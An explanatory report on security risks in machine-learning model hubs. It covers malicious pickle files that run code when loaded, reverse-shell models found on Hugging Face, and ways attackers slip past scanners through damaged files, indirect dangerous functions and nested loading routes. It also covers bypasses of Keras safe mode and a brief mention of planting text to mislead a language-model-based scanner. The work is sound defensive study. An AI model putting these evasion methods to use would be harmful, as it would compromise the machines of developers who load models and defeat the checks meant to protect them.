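# Why network perimeters fail to protect machine-learning model repositories, and what has been proposed instead

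## What a security perimeter assumes and what a model repository contains

Perimeter defence protects an organisation's computers by controlling what crosses the boundary of its network. Equipment at the boundary inspects traffic and blocks whatever breaks the rules, while machines inside communicate with each other under fewer restrictions. A model hub is a public service where anyone can publish and download machine-learning models and datasets; Hugging Face is the largest. Many organisations now build on models from these hubs. When an employee downloads a model, it crosses the boundary as an ordinary web transfer from an address that the organisation has usually decided to allow. How much the boundary protects against such a download depends on what its designers assumed and what the files contain.

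### How a perimeter works

A firewall is a device or program on the route between an internal network and the internet. It checks each connection against a list of rules, mostly about the connection's source, destination and type of service. An administrator can write the rules as a blocklist, which refuses the listed addresses, or as an allowlist, which accepts only the listed addresses, but neither kind of list is based on what a file does.

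A malware-scanning gateway opens web downloads and email attachments on their way in. At a minimum, it compares each file with signatures, which are characteristic fragments or fingerprints of known malware. Some gateways also open suspicious files on a disposable machine to watch what happens. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a gateway can do this only if the organisation has set it up to decrypt the traffic first.

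Traffic that passes the perimeter enters a trusted interior, where file servers and databases accept requests that they would refuse from outside. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, a reference document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) call such an interior an "implicit trust zone" and compare it to an airport boarding area, where everyone has gone through one checkpoint and counts as screened. The checkpoint cannot apply further rules to people who have already passed it, so more depends on that single inspection as the boarding area grows.

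Rose and colleagues write that early US federal security programmes enforced largely static policies at big choke points because this achieved the most effect for the effort. But an intruder who has taken over one machine inside the perimeter can go on to others. Security staff call this lateral movement, and Rose and colleagues rank it among the biggest challenges that federal agencies face. They add that perimeter firewalls are less useful against attacks that start inside and cannot protect remote workers or cloud services.

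### From de-perimeterisation to zero trust

People have criticised this design for more than twenty years. Jon Measham, then at Britain's Royal Mail, coined the word "de-perimeterisation" in a 2001 research paper. A loose group of corporate security chiefs took up the subject in the summer of 2003 and founded the Jericho Forum in January 2004 to work on it. They argued that the boundary between a company's network and the internet was already breaking down. They proposed protecting systems and data individually, with encryption, secure protocols and data-level authentication, instead of relying on the perimeter. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, named the broader idea "zero trust" in 2010.

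After Operation Aurora, a Chinese hacking campaign of 2009, Google developed BeyondCorp, the best-known early version of this approach, and described it in a series of articles from 2014 to 2018. Under BeyondCorp, an employee at a desk in a Google office gets no more access than one working from home. Before deciding whether to grant access to each application, software checks the user's credentials, a certificate that identifies the device, and the device's condition, such as whether it has current updates.

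The NIST document turned this line of thought into a general standard for US agencies and any other organisation that wanted to use it. Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate access decisions, one request at a time and with the fewest privileges the task needs, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Its seven tenets include that a request is not trusted just because it comes from the company network, that permission for one resource does not carry over to another, that access decisions consider the state of the device as well as the identity of the user, and that the organisation monitors the condition of everything it owns. In practice, access checks move as close as possible to the resource they protect, which shrinks the area where users and devices are trusted without further checks. Rose and colleagues present the tenets as an ideal and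 expect most organisations to combine zero trust with perimeter defence.

NIST's zero-trust tenets concern requests for access to an organisation's own resources, which leaves a gap for model hubs. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a later practice guide that NIST prepared with 24 collaborators, covers the same subject. A developer with valid credentials and a healthy laptop can pass every such check while downloading a model from a stranger. The tenets do not cover the stranger, because Rose and colleagues exclude anonymous public dealings on the ground that an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders. Zero trust in the NIST sense can therefore limit what a malicious file gets at once it is running, but it offers much less help in deciding whether to open the file. Covering that decision requires extending the principle to files, so that a downloaded artefact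 (any file from a repository), like a user or machine, is not trusted on the basis of its location.

### Five assumptions behind the perimeter

Perimeter designers rarely wrote down their assumptions. The list below is this report's own, not NIST's or the Jericho Forum's, and later sections test it against specific cases.

1. An inspector at the gate can recognise dangerous content. Signature scanning needs somebody to have met the threat before, or at least needs the threat to resemble something familiar.
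2. Data and programs are different things, and a gateway can tell which is which. Many organisations block installers and let documents through on this basis. Macros, the small programs inside office documents, caused trouble for it long before anyone shared models.
3. A source's name or address is evidence that its files are safe. Every allowlist depends on this. An allowlist entry for a hub's web address covers every account on the hub.
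4. What somebody approved last month is the same thing today. Approval tends to attach to a name, and the owner of a name can often change what stands behind it.
5. Other inside systems may trust whatever is already inside. This is the airport boarding area again.

These assumptions are reasonable, and they probably held well enough for a company that bought its software on discs from a few dozen vendors. A hub differs from such a vendor mostly in who supplies its contents.

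### Who supplies a model hub, and who draws on it

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so engineers take a model someone else has trained and either use it as is or train it further. Most of this exchange happens on Hugging Face, but ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub also host models. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, including more than 200,000 companies, and hosts over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets.

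The uploaders range from the largest technology firms to people known only by an account name. Nvidia, the chip maker, has released more than 500 models and 250 datasets there and, by Huang's account, contributes more than anyone else. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of one older file format and its risks, found over 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel that were available only in that format. In March 2025, when the hub held more than 1.8 million models, the same study counted 16,661 repositories with at least a thousand downloads a month, or roughly one in a hundred. Very few people may have looked at any given repository among the rest.

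Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) note in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that uploaders add thousands of models a day, which makes manual review impractical. They also describe how users, maintainers and contributors rely on one another. Users trust the platform's default settings and take reassurance from its reputation and download counts. The platform's maintainers trust contributors to publish safely, while contributors depend on the platform to verify and isolate what they publish. A file can therefore go unchecked even when all three groups act reasonably from their own point of view.

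Companies reach hubs both directly and through corporate mirrors, as Kellas and colleagues mention. A mirror is an internal server that stores copies of the hub's files and distributes them to staff. It can save bandwidth, and it gives the company a place to check files. If the company doesn't check them there, the mirror changes only the address from which a developer's machine fetches a file. The new address is internal, and under assumption 5 an internal address is a reason for trust.

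Nvidia agreed on 2 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion and announced the deal the next day. Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, as summarised in International Business Times' *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*, commits the company to letting people continue to upload and download the models and datasets of their choice. In late October, Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, relayed that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), the sale had not closed by 4 December and still needed regulatory clearance, and the target remained the first half of 2027. Huang writes that Nvidia can help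 improve the platform's safety, and it may. But because Nvidia has committed to keeping uploads open, users could still download files from strangers under either owner.

### Inside a repository

A repository is one published model or dataset, with all its files and their history. For a language model it typically contains the following.

| Part | What it holds | What reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that the model has learned, in one file or many; hundreds of gigabytes for the largest models | The loading library, and then the processor whenever the model runs |
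| Configuration | A short text file with the type of model and the number and size of its layers, and sometimes a pointer to Python files | The loading library, near the start |
| Python files | Program code for parts of the model that the library does not already have | The Python interpreter on the user's machine |
| Tokenizer | A vocabulary, and rules for cutting text into the numbered pieces that the model takes as input | The library, on every prompt |
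| Chat template | Text with conditions and loops in it, which sets how a conversation is laid out before the model reads it | A template engine, whenever a program passes in a conversation |
| Model card | A description, a licence and instructions for use | People, and the hub's own website |

The Python files are surprising, since one would expect a model to be data. Siddiq and colleagues explain that early neural networks consisted of standard layers, which a configuration file could describe completely. Newer designs often include parts that no library yet contains, such as a new way of tracking the order of words. Anyone who publishes such a design must also publish its code, or every user will have to rebuild the architecture by hand. Most of this code is there for a good reason, so banning it outright would block legitimate models.

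The chat template is easier to overlook. It may be a separate file or one field in the tokenizer's settings. It looks mostly like text, but a template engine executes the conditions and loops inside it. The template also adds words to the model's input, and users of a finished application normally never see them.

Even the model card has some influence on what code runs. Kellas and colleagues describe how engineers load a model with the library named in its documentation. Engineers often copy the loading instructions, which the repository's author wrote, from the same documentation.

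A dataset repository is simpler. It mostly contains records, such as passages of text, labelled images or pairs of questions and answers, which the publisher stores in tables or plain structured text. A dataset card describes the records, and often has a machine-readable header that lists which files are for training and which are for testing. Some dataset repositories, mostly older ones, also include a loading script, a Python file that fetches or rearranges the records. Without such a script, the repository may contain nothing that a scanner would classify as a program, but a model trained on the records still learns its behaviour from them.

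### From a load command to a running model

Siddiq and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example of how a model is ordinarily loaded. The developer writes a single call to `transformers`, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models. The call names the task (generating text) and the repository, and sets the option `trust_remote_code` to true. The process then runs roughly as follows, with italics marking each point where the developer's machine interprets content from outside.

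1. The library sends the repository's name to the hub. The name has two halves, the publisher's account (the namespace) and the model. Unless the developer has specified an exact version, the hub answers with whatever files stand under that name at the moment.
2. The library downloads files over an encrypted connection as it needs them and stores them in a cache, a folder on the developer's machine. Later loads can take the files from there.
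3. The library reads the configuration to learn what kind of model to build. *Outside content interpreted: the configuration, which selects the program code for the steps that follow.*
4. If the configuration points to Python files in the repository, the library imports them, and importing a Python file runs it. *Outside content interpreted: the publisher's code, with the same privileges as any other Python program that the developer starts.*
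5. The library builds an empty model and fills it with the weights. This is deserialization, the turning of a stored file back into objects in a program's memory. *Outside content interpreted: the weight files.*
6. The library sets up the tokenizer. *Outside content interpreted: the vocabulary and the splitting rules, and any Python file that comes with them.*
7. The developer's program passes in a conversation, and the template engine lays it out. *Outside content interpreted: the chat template.*
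8. The model computes a reply. *Outside content interpreted: the weights again, this time as behaviour.* If the surrounding program lets the model call other software, the reply can set off further actions.

The gateway can inspect only step 2. If it decrypts the traffic, it can see a very large transfer from an allowed address. Everything in italics happens later, on an internal machine, under the account of an employee who is entitled to be there. Loading a cached copy skips even that one inspection. Siddiq and colleagues point out that if an attacker manages to replace files in the cache, later loads may run the altered code without any network traffic, while the original repository stays clean.

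The `trust_remote_code` option lets the developer, not the network, control whether a repository's Python files run. When it is set to true, the repository's code can do everything that the developer's own programs can do, including reading files and opening connections. The option cannot allow the unusual layer and refuse the rest. When it is set to false, the library does not run the repository's Python files, and models that need them will not load. Even then, the other italic lines still apply. One of them, step 5, can still run a stranger's code, because some weight files are in pickle, Python's general storage format, and a pickle file can contain instructions that Python executes while loading the file.

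## Model files that run code when loaded, and the scanners that check them

PyTorch, the library most researchers use to build and train models, made pickle its official storage format in 2018, and much of the field followed. Pickle can save almost any object in a Python program's memory, but this flexibility also lets whoever writes a file run code of their choice on the computer of anyone who loads it.

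The pickle format is still common. Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of popular repositories on Hugging Face in March 2025, and users downloaded the repositories that offered no other format more than 400 million times a month. Newer projects seem to use it less. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

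### How Python executes a pickle file

Python reads a pickle file with a small interpreter that runs the file's instructions in order. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, and instructions add items to the top or remove them. Most instructions do routine things, such as adding a number to the stack or building a list. A few can import a function from any Python library on the machine, and others can call it.

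A saved calendar date shows how these work together. To store 1 December 2026, Python writes a file with roughly these steps.

1. Import `date` from Python's `datetime` library and put it on the stack.
2. Put four bytes on the stack, which hold the year, the month and the day.
3. Take both off, call `date` with the four bytes, and put the result on the stack.
4. Stop, and return the top item on the stack to the program that loaded the file.

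Suppose somebody replaces `date` with `print`, Python's function for showing text on the screen, and the four bytes with the word "hello". The file is still valid. Anyone who loads it sees "hello", because the interpreter calls `print` just as it called `date`. The same instruction can also import functions that delete files, start other programs or open network connections.

Pickle allows function calls because many objects in a model library are too complicated to store as plain values such as numbers and text. The library's developers instead specify a function that rebuilds each kind of object. The saving program writes that function's name and arguments into the file, and the loading program calls it.

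An attacker can put a harmful call in a file that also contains a complete working model. The developer then gets the expected results and has little reason to suspect anything. Security researchers have published warnings about pickle since 2011.

### What a network gateway can see of it

A typical PyTorch model file is a ZIP archive containing a fairly short pickle program and some very large blocks of numbers. Even a gateway that opens the archive finds no installer or other conventional program inside. Blocking all pickle files would be simple but would also block a large share of legitimate models.

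To judge the file, the gateway would have to parse the pickle language and recognize which function calls are normal for that model. The harmful part can be tiny. Loading one malicious model that Qin and colleagues analyzed took 258 recorded steps, only two of which mattered for security. Opening the file on a disposable machine helps only if that machine has the right model library and loads the file as the developer would.

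General-purpose antivirus software is poor at detecting malicious model files. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) compared verdicts on four models that researchers had built to demonstrate different attacks. ClamAV, a widely used open-source antivirus program, flagged none of them. VirusTotal, a service that passes each file to dozens of antivirus engines, flagged one, which only one of 77 engines detected. Signature engines could not be expected to recognise these models, since they were not malware in wide circulation, but the same is true of any new attack when it first appears.

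### Malicious models on Hugging Face in 2024 and 2025

In February 2024 JFrog, a software security company, reported about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face. The best known was in a repository called `baller423/goober2`. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to one the attacker controls that lets the attacker type commands on the victim's machine. Because the connection starts inside the network, a firewall that mainly blocks incoming connections lets it through. JFrog thought the uploader might have been a researcher, but the code would have opened the connection for anyone who loaded the model.

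Later the same year, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) reported a much larger search in *Models Are Codes*. With Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, they built a scanning system called MalHug and ran it for more than three months on the company's internal mirror of Hugging Face, so this mirror did serve as a security checkpoint. The scan covered 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, totaling 179.4 terabytes.

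MalHug takes a pickle file apart without running it. It looks for instructions that import or call functions and reconstructs the equivalent Python code. It does something similar for Keras, a model library whose files can contain custom Python code in "Lambda layers". It also extracts the loading scripts from datasets.

The system then applies taint analysis, which traces where a piece of data comes from and where it ends up. A script that reads the user's login name or contacts a website may be harmless, but one that sends the login name to a website deserves a closer look. The system also uses rules to search for known patterns of shell commands and disguised code, which tracing alone would miss. Experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand.

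Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models, 76 in pickle or a closely related format and 15 with Keras Lambda layers. They also found 9 malicious scripts among the 6,578 datasets that had a loading script. One stole passwords saved in Chrome and sent them to a remote server. Ten of the models came from one account and opened reverse shells to servers in several countries, including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. Their code resembled what JFrog had found, and one repository was named `baller10`, so the same person may have been involved. The account had labelled the models as research and warned people not to download them.

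That is about one model in 7,800 and one loading script in 730. The manual review showed that some of the flagged code was researchers' proofs of concept, so attackers were responsible for fewer than 91 models. But Zhao and colleagues had no reliable collection of known malicious models to test MalHug against, so nobody knows how many it missed.

In February 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, described two further models on Hugging Face that opened reverse shells, and named the technique "nullifAI". Whoever made the files had packed them in an unusual way and left the pickle program damaged partway through. Python runs the instructions in order, so those before the damage still ran, but Hugging Face's scanner failed on the broken files and flagged neither model. ReversingLabs thought the pair looked more like a trial of the method than an active campaign. Hugging Face removed the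 models within a day of the report, and the scanner's maintainers changed how it handles broken files.

### How scanners tell a harmful file from a harmless one

The simplest method is to check the file against a list of forbidden functions. ModelScan, an open-source scanner from the security company Protect AI, reads the pickle instructions without executing them and warns the user if they refer to a function on the list, such as Python's functions for running a system command or executing text as code.

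Fickling, a tool from the security firm Trail of Bits, flags any function that isn't on its list of permitted functions. Picklescan, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses, has both a list of permitted functions and a list of dangerous ones. If a function is on neither list, Hugging Face shows it with a warning on the repository's web page and lets the user decide whether to use the file.

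That decision can take a lot of work. Kellas and colleagues describe a popular model for finding names in English text, downloaded over a million times, whose page carried such a warning. They had to read its pickle instructions and then the source code of flair, the library that made it, to establish that the model was harmless. Few users will do this. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, expect people who keep seeing warnings on harmless models to stop reading the warnings.

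Hugging Face often flags pickle files. Qin and colleagues looked up its verdicts on 8,859 pickle files from recent popular repositories and found 5,840 labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected the 21 files labelled "unsafe" by hand and found nothing malicious. Another 685 pickle files had no valid verdict, and these also turned out to be harmless.

Data-flow tracing, the method behind MalHug's taint analysis, is meant to reduce such false alarms by checking what the code does with a function. For example, the function `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, accounted for 91.2% of the suspicious function references that MalHug's first filter picked up, 4,231 in all. An attacker can use `getattr` to reach dangerous functions indirectly, but Zhao and colleagues found no case of this.

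A scanner can also load the model and watch what happens. ModelTracer records the requests that the loading program makes to the operating system and raises an alarm if the program starts another program, opens a network connection or changes a file's permissions. This requires an isolated machine, because the harmful code has already run by the time the alarm is raised. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, ModelTracer missed 40 of 84 malicious models. ModelTracer also relies on a list of forbidden operations, and they attribute the misses to that list leaving out the reading and writing of files.

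### Why a forbidden list stays incomplete

Python has few inherently dangerous functions, and every scanner checks for them. But many functions in ordinary libraries call a dangerous one internally. For example, a testing or configuration routine may execute text from its caller as code. A scanner that compares names with a list won't flag the routine, because its name looks harmless.

Liu and colleagues searched for such functions in Python's built-in libraries and in three data and mathematics packages that many machine-learning developers have installed. Their program narrowed thousands of functions down to those that might pass an outsider's text to a dangerous function. A language model then wrote a test for each candidate, and the team ran the tests to confirm which candidates worked. After adding some by hand, the team had 133 usable functions and tried them all on four scanners. Protect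 AI's online service did best but missed 89% of them, and the other three scanners missed nearly all.

Maintainers can add the 133 names to their lists, but new libraries and new versions of old ones will bring more. Progress has also been slow. In 2026, Pradhan and colleagues ran 57 of this study's test models through the latest versions of the open-source scanners. Picklescan flagged seven, and ModelScan flagged none. An attacker can also evade any existing list by writing a new function and publishing it in Python's public package index, which accepts contributions from anyone.

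Scanners can also fail to reach the pickle instructions that a model library loads, and no list of functions would fix this. The instructions may be compressed, stored in an archive, or stored in an archive nested within another. Liu and colleagues counted 22 such loading routes in five widely used libraries. At the end of each route, they placed a dangerous call that every scanner would recognise if it got that far. On 19 routes, no scanner reached the call. They also found nine kinds of irregular file that make at least some scanners stop with an error, although the model library still loads them. Seven of these stopped all four scanners.

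Both problems arise because a scanner uses its own code to read model files, and that code does not behave exactly like the library's. The nullifAI models exploited such a difference. Any difference could let malicious code escape detection, and new ones can appear as the libraries change.

Responses to these findings were mixed. Protect AI upgraded its service and paid a $6,000 bounty, and the Keras maintainers closed the route in their library. The team behind TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models on servers, considered its route an intended feature. Nvidia closed one of two routes in NeMo, its toolkit for speech and language models, but postponed fixing the other for a year, writing that "we are currently unable to remediate it without rendering the application unusable".

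### Detection rates and false alarms

A tool that uses a list of permitted functions flags any function not on the list, so it catches unknown dangerous functions but also flags unknown harmless ones. Three studies measured this trade-off. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is the share of malicious models that a tool let through, and the second is the share of benign models that it flagged or refused to load. The weights-only loader is PyTorch's restricted version of the pickle interpreter, which permits only a fixed set of functions.

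| Tool | Method | Kellas and colleagues | Pradhan and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 10.7% / 6.3% | 100% / 0% | 8.4% / 4.9% |
| Picklescan | Both lists | – | 100% / 0% | 0% / 28.7% |
| Fickling | Permitted list | – | 0% / 94.5% | 1.2% / 99.5% |
| ModelTracer | Loading under observation | 47.6% / 0% | 10.6% / 0% | – |
| Weights-only loader | Permitted list, applied during loading | 0% / 37.7% | 32.0% / 1.8% | – |
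| PickleBall | Permitted list for each library, applied during loading | 0% / 20.2% | – | – |
| DITTO | Simulated loading and a language model | – | – | 0% / 0.7% |

The figures for the same tool differ so much mainly because the test sets do. Kellas and colleagues used 84 malicious models, almost all of which earlier scanners had found on Hugging Face, and 252 benign ones. (Their results are inconsistent on ModelScan. The table they publish gives 16 false alarms, while their text says there were none.)

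Pradhan and colleagues used 3,000 benign models and made 3,000 malicious ones, which rely on functions that were not on any list of forbidden functions. The malicious set is less varied than its size suggests, because the team built it from 1,000 ordinary models, 20 pieces of harmful code and three ways of inserting that code. The benign models had already passed Hugging Face's scanners, so Picklescan was very unlikely to raise false alarms on them.

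Picklescan's 100% detection rate also needs qualifying. When the same team uploaded examples to Hugging Face, the version of Picklescan that runs there marked two of the three kinds of attack as suspicious. Qin and colleagues appear to have counted such warnings about unknown functions as detections, which would explain both the 100% and the 28.7% false alarms they reported.

The third kind of attack completely evaded Hugging Face's scanners and got past PyTorch's weights-only loader in 961 of 1,000 cases. It replaces a permitted function with the attacker's own version under the same name, so checking names against a list cannot detect the change. However, the victim must first install a software package from the attacker, which already puts them in serious danger before they load any model. The attack seems more important as evidence that a permitted name is safe only on a machine nobody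 has tampered with than as a way to break into a computer.

Qin and colleagues tested scanners on 959 benign models and 92 malicious ones, 83 of which came from the earlier collection by Kellas and colleagues. Their error rates count only the files that each tool could read, and ModelScan read 833 of the 1,051. Picklescan's perfect score excludes seven malicious files that it could not scan. Those files used loading routes that Liu and colleagues had discovered.

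Even low false-alarm rates create a lot of review work when attacks are rare. MalHug found 76 malicious models among roughly 360,000 that used pickle or a related format. In that set, a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 28.7% would flag more than 100,000 harmless models for review, and one with a rate of 0.7% would flag about 2,500.

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, reached 0.7% by examining what a file does with each function. It opens the file through the model library, so it reaches the pickle instructions by the same route as a real load. It then simulates those instructions, recording imports and calls outside a permitted list without executing them. After discarding routine steps, it passes the rest of the record to a language model, which judges whether the behaviour fits the normal rebuilding of a model. DITTO can therefore recognise that a widely used image-recognition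 model calls `getattr` for an ordinary purpose, while the three older scanners in the test all flagged it.

DITTO's weak point is its language model. Across three runs with the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DITTO missed no malicious models but raised 20 false alarms. In 7 of these, the language model's reasoning described harmless behaviour but its verdict contradicted that reasoning. DITTO made no errors with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, most of them simple demonstrations that the language model judged too permissively.

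An attacker can also put text in the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test and DITTO detected the attack, but they acknowledge that more sophisticated attempts might succeed. A DITTO scan takes about four seconds per model, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the older tools.

### PickleBall and permission by library

Unlike scanners, restricted loaders replace the pickle interpreter on the user's machine with one that blocks calls to unapproved functions. The restriction applies when the instructions run, so nobody has to predict how the library will unpack the file.

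PyTorch has used its weights-only loader by default since version 2.6, but the loader's fixed list of allowed functions and classes is too short for many models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 contained a model the loader would reject. Those 219 repositories had a combined 79.6 million downloads a month. Some library maintainers have responded by turning the loader off in their own code, as in flair and NeMo, so users of those libraries may lose the protection without noticing.

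PickleBall, the alternative from Kellas and colleagues, makes separate lists of permitted code for each library, on the premise that the library's source code already shows what its models need. The user specifies the library and the class, or type of object, that a model file should produce. A program then reads the source code and builds two lists, one of the functions and classes that a file may import and a shorter one of those it may call.

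1. It starts with a queue that contains only the model's class.
2. It takes a class from the queue. If the class specifies a function for rebuilding its objects, that function goes on both lists, and the types of the function's arguments join the queue.
3. If the class specifies no such function, the class itself goes on the import list. Its subclasses and the types of its attributes (the parts that its objects contain) join the queue.
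4. It repeats this until the queue is empty, and never examines the same class twice.

A function that runs system commands appears on neither list unless the library needs it to rebuild a model.

During loading, PickleBall blocks every call that is not on the call list. It is less strict about unlisted imports, because Python code is hard to analyse completely and the lists sometimes omit something harmless. It replaces an unlisted import with a placeholder and raises an error only if the program later tries to use it. Models that carry leftover training details the program never reads can therefore still load.

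Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries. A model passed if it loaded and gave the same output on a test input as it did with ordinary pickle. With PickleBall, 201 models passed (79.8%), compared with 157 (62.3%) with the weights-only loader. PickleBall also stopped all 84 malicious models under every library's list. Making a list took a median of 14 seconds and is necessary only when the library changes. PickleBall usually delayed loading by less than a millisecond.

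PickleBall outperformed the weights-only loader only on four libraries, whose models the weights-only loader always rejected. PickleBall loaded 46 of those 95 models. On the other twelve libraries, it loaded 155 models, two fewer than the weights-only loader. Of the 51 models PickleBall failed to load, 44 belonged to YOLO, a popular family of models for recognising objects in images, whose files refer to the same components by inconsistent names. PickleBall loaded fewer than a third of the YOLO models, so a team that works mainly with YOLO would find it frustrating.

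PickleBall's perfect score on malicious models is limited evidence of its security. All of the models called functions that no model library needs, and existing scanners had already caught all but two. Qin and colleagues later found that one of the models was harmless. The test included no attack designed to get around PickleBall's own lists of permitted functions, which are broad. Models from sentence_transformers, a library for comparing the meaning of texts, called two functions during loading, while their list permitted 61. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions into something harmful. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but do not rule one out.

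PickleBall also takes some effort to set up. Its developers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis would work, which they attribute to limitations of the underlying analysis software. Pradhan and colleagues left it out of their comparison because someone must specify the library and class for each model, which they considered impractical for thousands of models. A company that uses a dozen approved libraries could probably manage the setup.

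PickleBall relies on the installed libraries being genuine, so replacing a permitted function with another of the same name might defeat it too. It checks only the pickle instructions, not Python files elsewhere in the repository or harmful behaviour in the weights.

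## Safer file formats and the code that still travels with a model

Scanners and restricted loaders try to make pickle safer, while a format that contains no instructions avoids the problem altogether. Weights are numbers, and to read them back a program needs to know only where each block starts and ends, its shape, and how many bytes each number takes. Hugging Face developed the safetensors format on this basis. It protects the weights well, but several other files in a repository can still run code on a user's machine.

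### How a safetensors file is laid out

In the specification that Hugging Face publishes, a file has three parts.

1. Eight bytes hold a single whole number, the length of the header.
2. The header follows in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. For each tensor (a block of numbers, such as the weights of one layer), it gives a name, the type of number, the shape, and the positions where the data start and end.
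3. The numbers themselves fill the rest of the file.

Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* uses OpenAI's GPT-2 language model as an example. One header entry describes a tensor of 768 four-byte numbers, with data running from byte 223,154,176 to byte 223,157,248 of the data section. That range is 3,072 bytes long, which equals 768 times four. A loading program can make this check for every tensor and reject a file if any of the sizes don't match.

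A pickle file can name a function for Python to call, but a safetensors header has no place for one. Tensor names are only labels, and the loading program copies the data into memory and treats it as numbers. A program hidden among the weights would load as unusual numbers and probably make the model worse. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the loading program, as in any software that reads untrusted files, but would have to find one first, whereas pickle runs code by design.

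Because the header is at the front of the file, a program can also list every tensor in a very large model by requesting only the first eight bytes and then the header from the hub.

### How far safetensors has replaced pickle

The studies described so far counted pickle files, so they measure the adoption of safetensors only indirectly. About half of the models in the 2024 MalHug scan used pickle or a related format. Among popular repositories, the share was 44.9% in March 2025, and 9.3% for those created between July 2025 and June 2026.

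Part of the rapid drop in pickle's share in these figures comes from leaving older repositories, which people still download, out of the last count. Subtracting any of these shares from 100% does not give the share of safetensors, because some repositories offer both formats and others use neither.

In January 2026, Siddiq and colleagues still described adoption of safer formats as low, and suspected that habit, inconvenience and a lack of incentives were to blame. Their study focuses on repositories that include their own Python code, and these repositories may not be typical of the hub.

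### PyTorch's restricted loading mode

For the pickle files that remain, PyTorch has the weights-only mode described earlier, the default since version 2.6 of January 2025. This mode still executes pickle instructions, so it leaves more room for mistakes than a program that only copies numbers. In April 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw, listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32434, that let a specially made file run code even in weights-only mode. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* notes that the US vulnerability database rated it 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Version 2.6 already contained the fix, so the people at risk were those who had followed the security advice and switched the mode on in an older version.

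### When a whole model is stored as data

A file of weights does not describe the calculations that use them, so the user also needs the model's code. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, argue that weights-only formats shift the problem of trust instead of solving it. Code from an unverified source can do everything that a malicious pickle file can. This is a minor concern for common model designs, because their code comes with a library the user has already installed.

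Some libraries also store the model's structure as data. Keras describes a model's layers in a JSON file and has a "safe mode", on by default, which blocks custom Python code in Lambda layers. Skops, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022 for scikit-learn models, also uses JSON and requires the user to approve any unfamiliar type of object before loading. Digregorio and colleagues examined both and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run code during loading.

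JSON can't run code, but a program that reads it may act on what it finds. Keras looked up the name of each layer in the file and accepted any Python function with that name, including functions that start other programs. After Digregorio and colleagues reported this (CVE-2025-1550, severity 7.3), Keras began to accept only names from a short list of trusted modules, most of them its own. The researchers then got around the list by using one function from inside Keras to turn safe mode off and another to load a model without safe mode.

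Keras also silently ignored the safe-mode setting when it loaded files in the older HDF5 format. Google's security team decided this didn't need fixing and wrote that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", but the Keras maintainers fixed it in version 3.11.3.

One flaw in Skops allowed a file to show the user a harmless name and run something else. The library checked a function's full name as written in the file, but then used only part of that name to find the function. The maintainers fixed this in version 0.12.0.

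Digregorio and colleagues also found that an attacker could use Hugging Face to distribute models that exploit these flaws without its scanners detecting them. Their survey of practitioners suggests that people tend to trust a setting because its name or documentation presents it as secure, so a weak "safe mode" may make users less careful.

ONNX, a format that works across many libraries, is more restrictive. It describes a model as a graph of predefined mathematical operations, and Digregorio and colleagues consider it unlikely that such a file could run arbitrary code. But the restriction also means that many scikit-learn models cannot be converted to ONNX, and that the format is better for running a finished model than for training it further.

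### How many models need their publisher's code

The `trust_remote_code` option, which lets the `transformers` library run a repository's own Python files, is off by default. Siddiq and colleagues counted the repositories on five platforms that contain such code, identifying them by a "custom code" tag or by Python files with the names that loading libraries search for.

| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
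|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

Only a small share of Hugging Face repositories need custom code, but they include prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1, so their share of downloads could be quite different. New models seem especially likely to need custom code. The number of such repositories created each month peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta and Alibaba both released new model families.

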